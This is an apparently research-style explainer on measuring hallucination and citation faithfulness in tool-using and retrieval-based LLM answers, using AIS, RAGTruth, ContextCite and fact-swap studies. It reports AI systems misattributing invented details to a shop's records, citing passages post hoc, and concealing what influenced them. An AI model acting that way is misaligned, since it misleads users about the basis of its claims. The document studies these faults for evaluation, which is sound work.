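For an answer based on tools, P should be what the claimed source returned while the model was producing the answer. If the answer cites a long document but the search returned only two passages from it, P is those two passages. This default is part of the synthesis, and some evaluation software uses a wider set. Arize, which makes such software, offers one check against a single block of retrieved text and another against the whole conversation, including tool activity.

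The program in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) accepts values from either the correct tool output or the user's question. That makes sense for finding invented values, but it can miss a false attribution. Suppose the customer had written, "I think you sent it with DHL on 3 May." A check that accepts the user's words could then pass an answer that says "our records show" this carrier and date, even though the shop's records contain neither.

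Gurram excludes the output of calls about the wrong person, place or item. If the assistant had looked up order 5521 by mistake and found DHL there, that output would not support a claim about order 5512.

Hu and colleagues judge each claim against the version of the source that the system saw during that run, because databases change. If a clerk fills in the carrier an hour after the assistant replies, a later check of the live database would pass a claim that had no support at the time.

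A claim that something is absent has to be checked against more evidence than a claim that something is present. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* checks for the presence of a tool call only in the cited events but checks for its absence across all recorded calls. The same reasoning applies to what tools return. If the shop's assistant had told the customer "you have no other orders", the payload for order 5512 could not have supported the claim. The assistant would have needed to search all of the customer's orders.

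In the example as it stands, the source is the payload with its three fields.

### Step four: ask whether the source supports the claim

Rashkin and colleagues provide the most exact definition of support, which they call Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. Let s be a sentence and c its context, which consists of the conversation so far and the time t. E(c, s) is the sentence's explicature, a paraphrase that a reader can understand without the conversation and that is true in exactly the same circumstances. The sentence is AIS if and only if it meets four conditions:

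1. The system provides a set of parts P of some corpus K along with s.
2. The meaning of s in context c is clear. If it is not, E(c, s) = NULL.
3. E(c, s) is a standalone proposition, which means a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time is known.
4. E(c, s), read as of time t, is attributable to P. This holds if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the statement "According to P, E(c, s)".

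The main example is a conversation about George Harrison. The user asks for his first solo album, and the system names *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was, and the system replies "25 years old". The explicature of that reply is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The shorter "George Harrison was 25 years old" would not be a standalone proposition because it leaves out the time. If the system had instead replied "the band was The Beatles", the explicature would be NULL because nobody had mentioned a band, and the reply would fail before anyone checked it against a source.

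The source in this example is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It does not give his age, but a reader can work it out, and Rashkin and colleagues count the sentence as attributable.

Another example is about the *Lord of the Rings* films. The source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the whole trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but to accept the claim, a reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy. The reader must also assume that all three times are for the theatrical editions, because the source specifies the edition only for the first film. Rashkin and colleagues list both examples as hard to judge because readers differ in background knowledge. Their definition allows arithmetic and other reasoning across several parts of a source, but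 they told annotators to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond the text. A strict annotator could therefore reject the total because the source does not specify the editions of the other two films.

The phrase "a chosen level of confidence" leaves the threshold open, so two teams using AIS can set different thresholds. Rashkin and colleagues limited this variation by telling annotators to reject misleading wording, missing context and small changes of detail.

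Errors of scope need particular care. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes an answer that cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) for a 30-day rule. The source is real and on topic, but the paper calls the answer overbroad. A checker who only looked for "30 days" in the cited rule would miss the error. The paper also requires the authority to apply in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date, which goes beyond AIS's definition of support.

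A statement can fail AIS without being a hallucination. An openly labelled guess fails the first condition because it has no source, and a question fails the third. Step two has already excluded both because neither presents a claim as coming from a source. Passing AIS does not establish that the source is right or that the model took the claim from it.

The order record supports only one of the four claims. "According to the order record, order 5512 has shipped" is accurate, but adding "according to the order record" to the claims about the date, the carrier or the delivery time would make them inaccurate.

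### Step five: name the kind of absence

A missing fact can have several causes, and each needs a different fix. For example, better handling of null fields will not help if the assistant never queried the database.

Published labels cover most of the possibilities, but no single set covers them all. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) distinguishes between models that never run a needed tool, models that run it but ignore the result, and models that add invented details to the result. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a large collection of labelled answers, divides unsupported text into conflicts and baseless information, each either evident or subtle. The table combines these labels with others already described.

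| Kind of absence | What the log shows | Closest published label or case |
|---|---|---|
| No lookup | No call to the purported source ran | "Tool-Skip" (Soni); "fabricated tool call" (Basu) |
| Nothing usable returned | A call ran, but its payload contains no readable value | The garbled balance in the tests by Sethi and colleagues |
| Record silent | The payload is readable but contains nothing on the point | "Output-Fabrication" (Soni); "baseless information" (Niu and colleagues) |
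| Record contradicts | The payload gives a different value | "Fact mismatch" (Basu); "conflict" (Niu and colleagues) |
| Wrong source named | Another retrieved source supports the claim | Part of "misgrounded" (Magesh and colleagues) |

The matches are approximate. Soni's "Tool-Skip" includes any answer given without a needed tool call, even if the answer does not suggest that a lookup took place. Including such answers can change a reported rate considerably, since skipping was the most common failure for 18 of the 19 models that Soni ranked. The best of them, Grok-4.3, skipped the tool in 11.80% of the 750 tasks that needed one and invented details after a call in only 0.13%. Anyone calculating a hallucination rate from these figures would first have to find out how many of the answers given without a needed call implied a lookup.

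To identify a missing lookup, the checker should use the log of executed calls, not the model's text, because the text can include calls that never ran. In the setup Gurram studied, a model could write a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The software then accepted the answer and ended the task without running the call.

Some claims fit more than one row, so the checker needs a fixed order. It first checks whether the purported source contradicts the claim. If it doesn't, but another retrieved source supports the claim, the fault is "wrong source named". If neither applies, the checker looks at whether a call ran and returned anything readable, and if so, marks the record as silent. Gurram resolves overlaps similarly, giving each run the first label in a fixed list whose condition is met.

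The shop's answer then comes out as follows:

| Claim | Purported source | What the payload contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 5512 has shipped. | Order database | Status "shipped" | Supported |
| It shipped on 3 May. | Order database | No date | Hallucination: record silent |
| It shipped with DHL. | Order database | Carrier null | Hallucination: record silent |
| Parcels usually take two to four days. | None, unless the shop promises to answer only from its records | Nothing on delivery times | Baseless addition; a hallucination only if the shop makes that promise |

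The label for the DHL claim would change if the assistant had retrieved different data. If the carrier field contained "UPS", the record would contradict the claim. If the whole payload were unreadable, the assistant would have had nothing usable. If the assistant had also retrieved a warehouse email that named DHL, the email would support the claim, but the answer would have credited the wrong source.

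### Null fields

A null carrier field supports neither "DHL" nor "no carrier has been assigned". Niu and colleagues met this problem when they had models write descriptions of local businesses from structured records. Some models treated null as "no". The records normally marked a negative with "False" or "No", so the team labelled these statements as baseless information and gave them an extra tag. The tag covers 1,642 of the 14,289 hallucinated spans, or stretches of text, in the collection (11.5%). For GPT-4 it covers 59% of the hallucinated spans in the business descriptions, so accepting null as "no" would have cut that model's count on this task by more than half.

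The right way to read a null carrier depends on the database. If the shop's documentation defines it as "not yet assigned", and the assistant retrieved that definition, then the retrieved sources support the claim that no carrier has been assigned. Without a definition, the assistant can still tell the customer that the order record lists no carrier, because that describes only the record.

### Arithmetic

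Calculations from retrieved numbers should pass if the source contains every input, the calculation is correct, and the result does not depend on a doubtful assumption. If the order record gives a shipping date of 3 May and a retrieved policy gives a delivery time of two to four days, the assistant can fairly tell the customer to expect the parcel between 5 and 7 May. But that range could be wrong if the policy means working days.

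Gurram's program accepts averages, minimums, maximums, ranges and unit conversions. Removing the allowance for averages and similar figures lowered the agents' measured accuracy from 46.8% to 45.0%, so the allowance mattered little on those tasks. It would matter more for an assistant that mainly summarises tables.

Some checks on inferences are too weak. To verify the claim that Alice seems stressed, Basu's program confirms that the tool returned emails from Alice. This check would catch an inference from emails that do not exist, but it would pass the same claim if the emails were cheerful.

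### Common knowledge

Models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their knowledge goes out of date, so Niu and colleagues flagged even additions that may be true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. They tagged these additions separately so that other researchers could exclude them. The tag covers 13.5% of hallucinated spans overall and about 29% of those in answers to questions. Arize's check is narrower and covers only "situation-specific facts" that are missing from the input or contradict it.

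It helps to separate the knowledge a reader needs to understand the source from the knowledge the answer adds. In the film example, a reader needs to know which films belong to the trilogy, and a reasonable test can allow for that. But if the answer says that the third film won the Academy Award for Best Picture and credits this to the page of running times, it fails the test because the page does not contain that fact.

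Additions are difficult to judge when they sound like common sense but are not true in every case. One recipe in RAGTruth calls for onions, and a model changed this to "cooked onions". Niu and colleagues labelled the change as subtle baseless information. Many cooks would make the same assumption, but someone reading the model's version can't tell that the source didn't say whether the onions should be cooked.

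### Hedged claims

A hedge helps only if it changes what the answer attributes to the source. "Our records show it probably shipped with DHL" still fails because the payload doesn't indicate which carrier is likely. "The record lists no carrier, but my guess is DHL" passes because it doesn't attribute the guess to the record. If a splitter removed "my guess is", the checker would wrongly flag the claim, so Yu and colleagues keep such qualifiers.

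When a tool fails, Sethi and colleagues label an answer as hedged if it gives a value with a warning that the value may be unreliable, and as fabrication if it gives a value without a warning. The distinction is sensible, but a hedged answer can still misstate where its value came from. For example, "Our records show $4,182.30, though this may be out of date" includes a warning about the figure's age but still attributes the figure to records that returned no such figure.

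The opposite error occurs when the source is uncertain and the answer is not. If the record contained "expected to ship on 3 May", the claim that the order shipped on 3 May would go beyond it, even though the date matches.

### Facts in the database that the assistant did not retrieve

Suppose the shop keeps a separate shipping table that lists DHL and 3 May for order 5512, but the assistant queried only the order table. The claims about the date and the carrier are then true and appear in the shop's records, but they still fail the test because the payload does not contain them.

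A reasonable objection to this result is that a customer who reads "our records show" cares about the company's records, not which table the assistant queried. On that reading, the answer has not misled anyone about what the records contain. For settling a complaint from that customer, the whole database is the right source to check.

The payload is the better choice for testing the assistant. Unless the details came from somewhere else in the retrieved record, the assistant had no evidence for them and happened to be right. It could give the next customer the wrong carrier in the same way. An auditor can also compare the answer with a saved payload months later, when the database may have changed. Recording that the missing details were in the shipping table is still useful, because the developer then knows that the assistant could have found them by querying it.

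## Does a supported citation show that the answer came from that source?

Finding a claim on the cited page shows that the page supports it, but not that the model got the claim from that page. If the model learned the same fact in training, it might have written the same sentence without the page. The "according to" test does not determine whether the model used the page.

### Three conditions and the Berlin example

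*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the system must have retrieved the document, the document must support the statement, and it must have causally affected the statement. This standard is stricter than the one for a faithful answer, which requires only support.

In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system answers "Berlin", citing two documents. Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, and document 2 praises the city's nightlife. If the model took the answer from document 1, its citation of that document is faithful. If the model generated the answer from its training and then cited document 1 because it agreed, the citation is post-rationalised but correct. If the model cited document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is post-rationalised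 and wrong.

A support check flags the citation of document 2, but it can't distinguish the two ways of arriving at document 1, because both produce the same answer and citation.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

To look for post-rationalised citations, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave it questions from real users, each with five Wikipedia passages. They took short cited phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", from its answers and pasted each one onto a passage that the model had not cited for it. Then they asked the question again and counted how often the model cited the altered passage for that phrase.

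The model cited the doctored passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the passage was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The phrase reappeared in only 63% to 70% of the new answers, and these citation rates appear to cover only those answers.

The paper's abstract presents the highest figure, 57%, as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, which is more than the experiment can show. The figure is how often the model cited the doctored passage in the condition where it did so most often. It does not estimate how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised. Nor does it show that the answers came from memory, since a model could write the answer from the right passage and only then choose a citation by matching words. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one phrase, so the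 doctored passage may sometimes have been cited alongside the original passage without replacing it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and allowed only one citation per sentence. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

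On three sets of Wikipedia questions, the model cited the passage containing the planted words for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims. On web passages from RAGTruth, the rate was 2.9%. These rates cover passages that the search had returned but the model had not cited for the claim before the planting, so the comparison rate without planting is zero.

When words are planted in passages already cited elsewhere in the answer, counting any citation of those passages gives a rate of 79% to 90%. This isn't evidence that the planted words caused the citations, because the rate without them is 100%, since the experimenters picked passages that had been cited. Wallat and colleagues tried to count only citations for the chosen phrase, so this mistake probably doesn't explain their 55%.

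Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the model might have been following instructions when it cited the doctored passage, since the prompt told it to use only the passages and the planted words were in that one. They did not check by hand how often this alternative explanation applies. It is hard to accept in the Ledger case, where the pasted fragment stops before naming the role.

### Removing retrieved text

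A more direct test of influence is to remove some of the retrieved text and see whether the answer changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general method and distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that cause a model to write it. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence causes the resulting claim even if nothing in the context supports it.

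ContextCite splits the context into sentences and makes a number of copies, each with a random selection of sentences left out. For each copy it calculates how probable the original response would be. Let vᵢ be 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and let f(v) be the probability of the response. The method then fits a simple formula:

log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + Σ wᵢ vᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the influence score of sentence i, and b is a constant. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero. This is why 32 copies were enough in one example with a 98-sentence context. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context, the method ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

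A low score does not prove that the model ignored a sentence. If two passages name Berlin as the capital, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, and a model that remembers the fact may not need either. A high score can also mislead, because any deletion disturbs the prompt. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), an answer about the nationality of two film directors cited exactly the right documents. Deleting the ten retrieved documents one at a time showed only weak influence for one cited document, while deleting any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations.

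One way to control for the effect of editing the context is to include a placebo edit. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) measures the effect of removing the correct answer from the context, then subtracts the effect of a matched placebo removal. In all twelve comparisons, the difference exceeded 25 points on F1, a 100-point score for overlap with the correct answer. Editing alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

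### Sensitivity of single sentences

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, uses removal to find unsupported sentences. A separate model, the scorer, reads a finished answer once with the retrieved context c and once without it. Each time, it calculates the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. For a sentence y with |y| tokens:

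gap(y) = (1 / |y|) Σ [ log p(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, c) − log p(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, no context) ]

A large gap means that the context made the sentence much easier to predict, while a small gap is a sign that the sentence may be unsupported. Bouke measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported sentence is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

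With a scorer of 14 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.745 on RAGTruth, 0.700 on meeting summaries and 0.603 on short factual answers. Giving every sentence the score of its whole answer lowered these to 0.690, 0.668 and 0.535. A prompted judge did better on RAGTruth, at 0.853. But a scorer of 1.5 billion parameters reached 0.717 with about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation.

The failures follow from the formula. The context also makes an unsupported sentence on the same topic easier to predict, so the scorer can miss it. If the scorer can already predict a supported sentence without the context, adding the context changes the score little, and the sentence may be wrongly flagged. This probably explains the weak result on short factual answers. Bouke also removes one chunk of the context at a time to find the supporting passage, which can fail when several chunks contain the same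 evidence.

Because the scorer did not write the answers, the gap measures how much the context helps one model predict another model's sentence. The model that wrote the sentence may have worked differently, so the gap is an indirect test of where a claim came from.

### The same question with and without the evidence

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested whether models change their behaviour when the evidence disappears. They built 3,344 pairs, each with one question and two contexts. One context contained the information needed to answer the question, and they had removed, replaced or blurred that information in the other. They told 39 models to answer only from the context, and to reply "I don't know" if they could not.

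Of the 39 models, 35 answered when the evidence was missing more often than they declined when it was present. With reasoning on, Qwen3.6-27B answered 56.6% of the questions with insufficient context and declined only 2.1% of those it could have answered. With reasoning off, it answered about 28% of the questions with insufficient context. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, answered correctly with the evidence and declined without it in 64.4% of pairs.

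All the models sometimes gave the correct answer after the information was removed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to memory, though remaining clues or lucky guesses may explain some of these answers. The test also can't rule out that a model uses the evidence when it is there and relies on memory only when it is missing.

### Changing a fact

Changing a fact in the passages shows whether a model answers from them or from its memory, because the two then disagree. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, had six open models answer 800 questions from five passages each. They looked for a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that reported the false value had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had used its memory.

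When the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of them. When they dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model answered 1967. Across the six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims whose origin the test could determine came from memory. The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of these remembered claims, about as often as they did to claims taken from the passages. Abbas and colleagues also summarise *How Do LLMs Cite?*, a study of the internal workings of one model, which found that shallow rules produce the citation in parallel with the answer. That would explain why remembered claims also get citations.

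The rates depend heavily on how the experimenters edit the text. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the original year. Correcting this, and dropping questions that contained the answer, cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also varied with the size of the edit. For the same model, it was 4.6% when they moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The test therefore partly measures whether a model notices an absurd date, such as 1967 for the iPhone, which a model is right to reject.

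Abbas and colleagues also used these results to check other methods. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite separated remembered claims from the rest with an AUC of 0.507, barely better than guessing. An entailment model did no better than chance on any of the six models. They argue that the entailment model failed because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with what it remembers. That is plausible for ordinary passages, but it can't explain this experiment, because after the swap none of the passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its 35 remembered claims contained the remembered value. The entailment model should have detected the conflict, so its failure reflects the weakness of that checker as much as the limits of checking support.

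Asking the model what it relied on is an unreliable alternative. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, added a suggested answer to each question and then asked again four times without it. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer with the suggestion present and at most once in the four repeats. Nine of eleven leading models disclosed only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 disclosed 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. The suggestions came from users, so the rates may differ for retrieved documents.

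### Is support enough for the reader?

For a single answer, the reader needs to know whether the cited document supports the claim, not where the model got it, and can check by opening the document. If document 1 names Berlin as the capital, the reader loses nothing if the model already knew that. Similarly, a lawyer who remembers a case and then looks up the citation has done nothing wrong.

Whether an answer came from the cited source matters most for answers that nobody has checked yet. A model that answers from what it learned in training, without using the source it cites, will look reliable as long as what it learned is correct. Once a fact has changed, the model may give the old answer and cite a page that contains the new one. A reader who trusts the citation without opening the page will not notice the error. A developer who tested only whether the citations supported the answers,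 using facts the model had learned correctly, would have had no warning.

Some of the evidence supports this reply. The Seljuk answer has this form, since it gives a remembered date but cites passages that give a different one. Zhang and colleagues also included contexts that contradict real-world facts, and all 39 models gave the expected answer less often with these than with the original contexts. For Gemma-4-31B, the share of wrong answers rose from about 6% to about 45%. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong answers came from memory.

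Other results suggest that models rely on memory less than the reply assumes. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages. When given altered passages, the model still followed them for 191 of those claims (87%).

Both experiments put the error in the passage, while the model's memory was mostly correct. Critics worry about the reverse case, in which the passage is correct and the model's memory is wrong. The smallest change of date is probably the closest match to an outdated memory, and there 4.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims and 8.5% of Qwen2.5-14B's came from memory. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

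The dispute matters least for facts that a model could not have learned in training, such as a customer's bank balance. If the cited source supports such a fact, that is good evidence that the model got it from there, unless the user or another tool also supplied it.

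## How do human annotators mark unsupported content, and how well do they agree?

Annotators read each answer alongside the retrieved text and mark whatever the text does not support. Researchers also use human labels to train and test many automatic checkers. Rashkin and colleagues have annotators answer two yes-or-no questions about a whole output, while Niu and colleagues have them highlight the exact words that are unsupported.

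### Two yes-or-no questions

In Rashkin and colleagues' procedure, the annotator first sees the model's output and any earlier turns of the conversation, but not the source. For a summary, the first question is "Is all of the information relayed by the system summary interpretable to you?" One summary failed partly because it mentioned "the white chevrolet suv" as though the reader already knew about it. If the annotator answers no, the annotation of that item ends.

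If the annotator answers yes, the source appears, and the second question is whether it supports everything in the output, which annotators judge with the "according to" test. The source is hidden at first because people tend to be forgiving of unclear text, and seeing the source would help them fill the gaps. Annotators can also flag an item as impossible to judge, for instance because the text is corrupted or the source requires expert knowledge.

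The nine annotators worked full-time in Hyderabad, India, and were native speakers of Indian English with no background in linguistics. In a pilot of 50 to 100 items, they justified every answer in writing, which showed the researchers where the instructions were failing. Annotating a news summary took more than eleven minutes in the pilot. By the end of the study, it took about four and a half minutes, and annotating a reply in a conversation took 73 seconds.

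Five annotators judged each output, and their majority vote set the label. The outputs came from two sets of conversations (QReCC and Wizard of Wikipedia), one set of news summaries and one of sentences describing tables, usually with 200 outputs per model. On QReCC, as expected, outputs from models trained for the task passed the second question about 87% of the time when the model had seen the source document, and 22% to 25% when it had not.

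Only 54% of the understandable reference summaries passed, although journalists had written them to accompany the articles. Some relied on a headline or picture, or on what sports fans would already know. Human-written text is therefore not necessarily a good model of faithfulness.

To measure agreement, the team used Krippendorff's alpha, which reads like kappa but can handle more than two annotators.

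| Material | Understandable? Pairs agreeing | Alpha | Supported? Pairs agreeing | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 80% | 0.46 | 89% | 0.69 |
| QReCC conversations | 96% | 0.91 | 89% | 0.76 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia conversations | 93% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.79 |
| Table descriptions | 95% | 0.84 | 92% | 0.74 |

Annotators agreed fairly well throughout on whether content was supported. They agreed least on whether a news summary was understandable, which depends on what the reader knows. For example, they rejected a summary about a football club's 42-year-old kit man who "kept a clean sheet", which a football fan might have understood easily.

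Annotators can also agree with one another and still be too lenient. Two of the researchers labelled 50 items each from QReCC and a set of news summaries, discussing them until they reached a consensus. The annotators' alpha for support against that consensus was 0.54 on QReCC and 0.61 on the news summaries, both lower than their agreement with one another. The researchers were usually stricter. Most of the QReCC disagreements were about names, as when a reply mentioned "john mayer" and the document had only "mayer".

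### Highlighting words in RAGTruth

Niu and colleagues built RAGTruth from 2,965 inputs. These were everyday questions with three web passages each, records and customer reviews of restaurants and nightlife businesses, and news articles to summarise. Six models from 2023 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) each wrote one response to every input, for a total of 17,790 responses.

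The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field and earned $25 an hour. Each saw a page with the source and all six responses, highlighted every unsupported stretch of text and assigned it one of four types:

| Type | What the source contains | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The record marks reservations as "false". | The restaurant takes reservations. |
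| Subtle conflict | A reviewer struggled to get a table because the place is always crowded. | The restaurant is in a crowded area. |
| Evident baseless information | The record lists takeout. | The restaurant offers takeout and delivery. |
| Subtle baseless information | A reviewer praises the happy hour. | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. |

An evident conflict, such as a wrong number, is easy to verify, while a subtle one shifts the meaning. Evident baseless information is invented detail, and the subtle kind extends the source with an inference or a common assumption. The examples do not follow this division closely. Invented opening hours are labelled subtle and an invented delivery service evident, and it is hard to see why. The distinction between conflict and baseless information is therefore probably more reliable than the one between evident and subtle.

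The paper's main example is a question about preparing for an ultrasound. The retrieved passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks for good pictures, and between 24 and 30 weeks for the best ones. A model advised an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The annotation highlights that phrase as an evident conflict. An annotator who skims for matching words could easily miss the conflict, because both the range and the words "best pictures" appear in the passage.

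Two annotators labelled each response independently, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. Niu and colleagues do not correct these figures for chance. If both annotators flagged responses at the final overall rate of 43.1%, they would agree by chance on about 51% of responses, and kappa for whole responses would be a little over 0.8. The span figure is harder to interpret because the paper does not define how closely two highlights had to match. Still, the annotators evidently found it easier to agree on whether a response contained a fault than on where the fault was.

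The flag for additions that may be true covers about 10% of the highlighted spans in business descriptions and 8% in summaries, a much smaller share than in answers to questions. The flag for null values read as "no" can change a comparison between models. In the business descriptions, GPT-4 had 354 highlighted spans and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 384, but excluding the spans with this flag leaves 145 for GPT-4 and 315 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

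### The rates of 2023

RAGTruth's hallucination rates come from models that are now long out of date. Annotators found unsupported text in 29.1% of answers to questions, 30.9% of summaries of older news, 27.6% of summaries of recent news and 68.6% of business descriptions. RAGTruth reports that GPT-4 hallucinated least often. GPT-4 did have the fewest unsupported spans (485, against 533 for GPT-3.5 Turbo), but GPT-3.5 Turbo had slightly fewer responses containing unsupported text (401, against 406 for GPT-4).

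Niu and colleagues attribute the poor result on business descriptions to inconsistent handling of the structured records, especially times and attributes. Null values account for only 17.7% of the spans in that task, so they can't be the main cause. The prompt probably contributed too. It asked for 100 to 200 words of detailed description, though many fields held only "true" or "false". The question-answering prompt included a sentence for models to use if the passages lacked the answer, while the business prompt only instructed them not to make anything up. Even GPT-4 had faults in 28% of its business descriptions, compared with 5% of its answers to questions.

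*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends reporting RAGTruth results separately for each task because of this gap. A program that flagged every business description and passed everything else would match the human labels on 70% of the responses without checking any claims.

### Answer, sentence, claim or span

The unit of text that annotators label determines which errors a label can show. In TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 labelled answers presented in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, annotators label each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (adding nothing that bears on the question). In one example, the source gives the date and place of the Battle of Gettysburg and describes it as the war's turning point and its costliest battle, but gives no casualty figure. The second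 sentence of the model's three-sentence answer gives the place correctly but adds that the battle "resulted in over 50,000 casualties". The table shows how an annotator could record this error in four different units.

| Unit | What the annotator marks | What the label hides |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | The answer | Where the fault is, and that the other two sentences have support |
| Sentence | The middle sentence | That the place in the same sentence has support |
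| Claim | "The battle resulted in over 50,000 casualties." | Faults in how claims fit together, or in words lost during splitting |
| Span | "over 50,000" | Omissions, which leave no words to highlight |

Annotators who give each answer a single label can flag an answer that puts events in the wrong order, but they give an answer with one wrong number the same label as an entirely invented answer.

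Sentence labels can hide small errors because annotators seem to judge a sentence by its overall impression. *Averaging Bias* (2026) tested this on two sets of summaries by splitting sentences that people had labelled faithful into smaller claims. All five judges found at least one unsupported claim in 13.9% of these sentences in the first set and 9.8% in the second. An annotator then checked ten of the suspect sentences from each set and confirmed an error in four from the first and five from the second. At those rates, roughly one in twenty sentences labelled faithful would contain a missed error, although ten sentences per set is a very small sample.

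Claim labels depend on how the answer is split into claims. If a splitter reduced the ultrasound advice to "schedule a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks", the annotator would correctly mark the claim as supported and never see the error, which is in the omitted words "for the best pictures".

Span labels show a developer exactly what to fix, but some errors have no clear start or end in the text. *Averaging Bias* lists missing qualifications among the errors it confirmed. If a model drops "in some cases", an annotator can only highlight the words around the gap, and two careful annotators may highlight different words.

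None of these units records whether the answer credited the right source. Under the TRIVIA+ guidelines, annotators ignore wrong reference numbers because the numbers are removed before a user sees the answer. This is reasonable for that product, but a claim credited to the wrong document would be marked as supported. Researchers who want to catch misgrounded claims have to ask annotators about citations separately.

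Smaller units do not guarantee better agreement either. After two rounds of training, the 18 TRIVIA+ annotators were individually right about 77% of the time, and right 89% of the time when two of them agreed. The team therefore started with two annotators per sentence and added two more, then another two, if the votes remained split. Later it dropped the weakest annotators and used three for each answer. Where three people had voted, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.46. Agreement was low partly because the source texts averaged 9,300 characters, about seven times the length of those for RAGTruth's questions, and because the team had looked for answers likely to contain errors.

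### How many of RAGTruth's labels are wrong?

RAGTruth's errors matter because researchers have few alternatives. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public retrieval benchmark with human labels fine enough to test detectors word by word. In October 2026, *LEMON* (2026) still used RAGTruth's released labels unchanged for three of the original models.

Yu and colleagues, who built the checker RT4CHART, also re-annotated 2,675 responses from RAGTruth's test portion. A language model first audited the responses. The team kept the original labels where the audit agreed with them, and found more than 98% correct in a check of 70 such cases. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of the 1,546 responses where the audit disagreed, then settled their differences by discussion.

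Compared with the original labels, the new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses and 3.1 times as many spans. The reviewers found at least one unsupported span in each of 676 responses that originally had no highlighted text, a quarter of all the responses they covered. An earlier project, RAGTruth++, re-annotated 408 responses and increased the number of spans from 86 to 865.

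Some of the missed errors are obvious. One source reports that an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another case, the model changed a plaintiff's name from Joe Doe to John Doe. Other cases depend on how strictly one reads. One source calls Turkey the easiest place to enter Syria from, and the model called it a "common route". Unsupported generalisations like this are the largest group, at 38.6% of the 3,540 new spans, followed by numerical and logical errors at 25.4%.

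There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the correction. The paper gives 1,546 both as the number of responses the auditor flagged and as the number whose labels changed. If both figures are right, the reviewers changed labels in every response the auditor flagged. Reviewers who start from a machine's flag may be too ready to accept it, and machines often flag too much. When *LEMON* used a language model to label responses from newer systems, the model's main error was flagging supported text. Yu and colleagues also tested their detector on the labels they had revised.

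Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found errors in the opposite direction. They collected 1,749 pairs of a statement and a document from 14 benchmarks, including 100 pairs from RAGTruth, and had four language models judge them. People reviewed a pair if at least one model disagreed with the original label and three checks by language models found no fault in that model's reasoning. Of the 344 pairs reviewed, 117 (6.7% of the whole collection) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. These are minimum figures, because the method can't find an error that all four models share with the original annotators.

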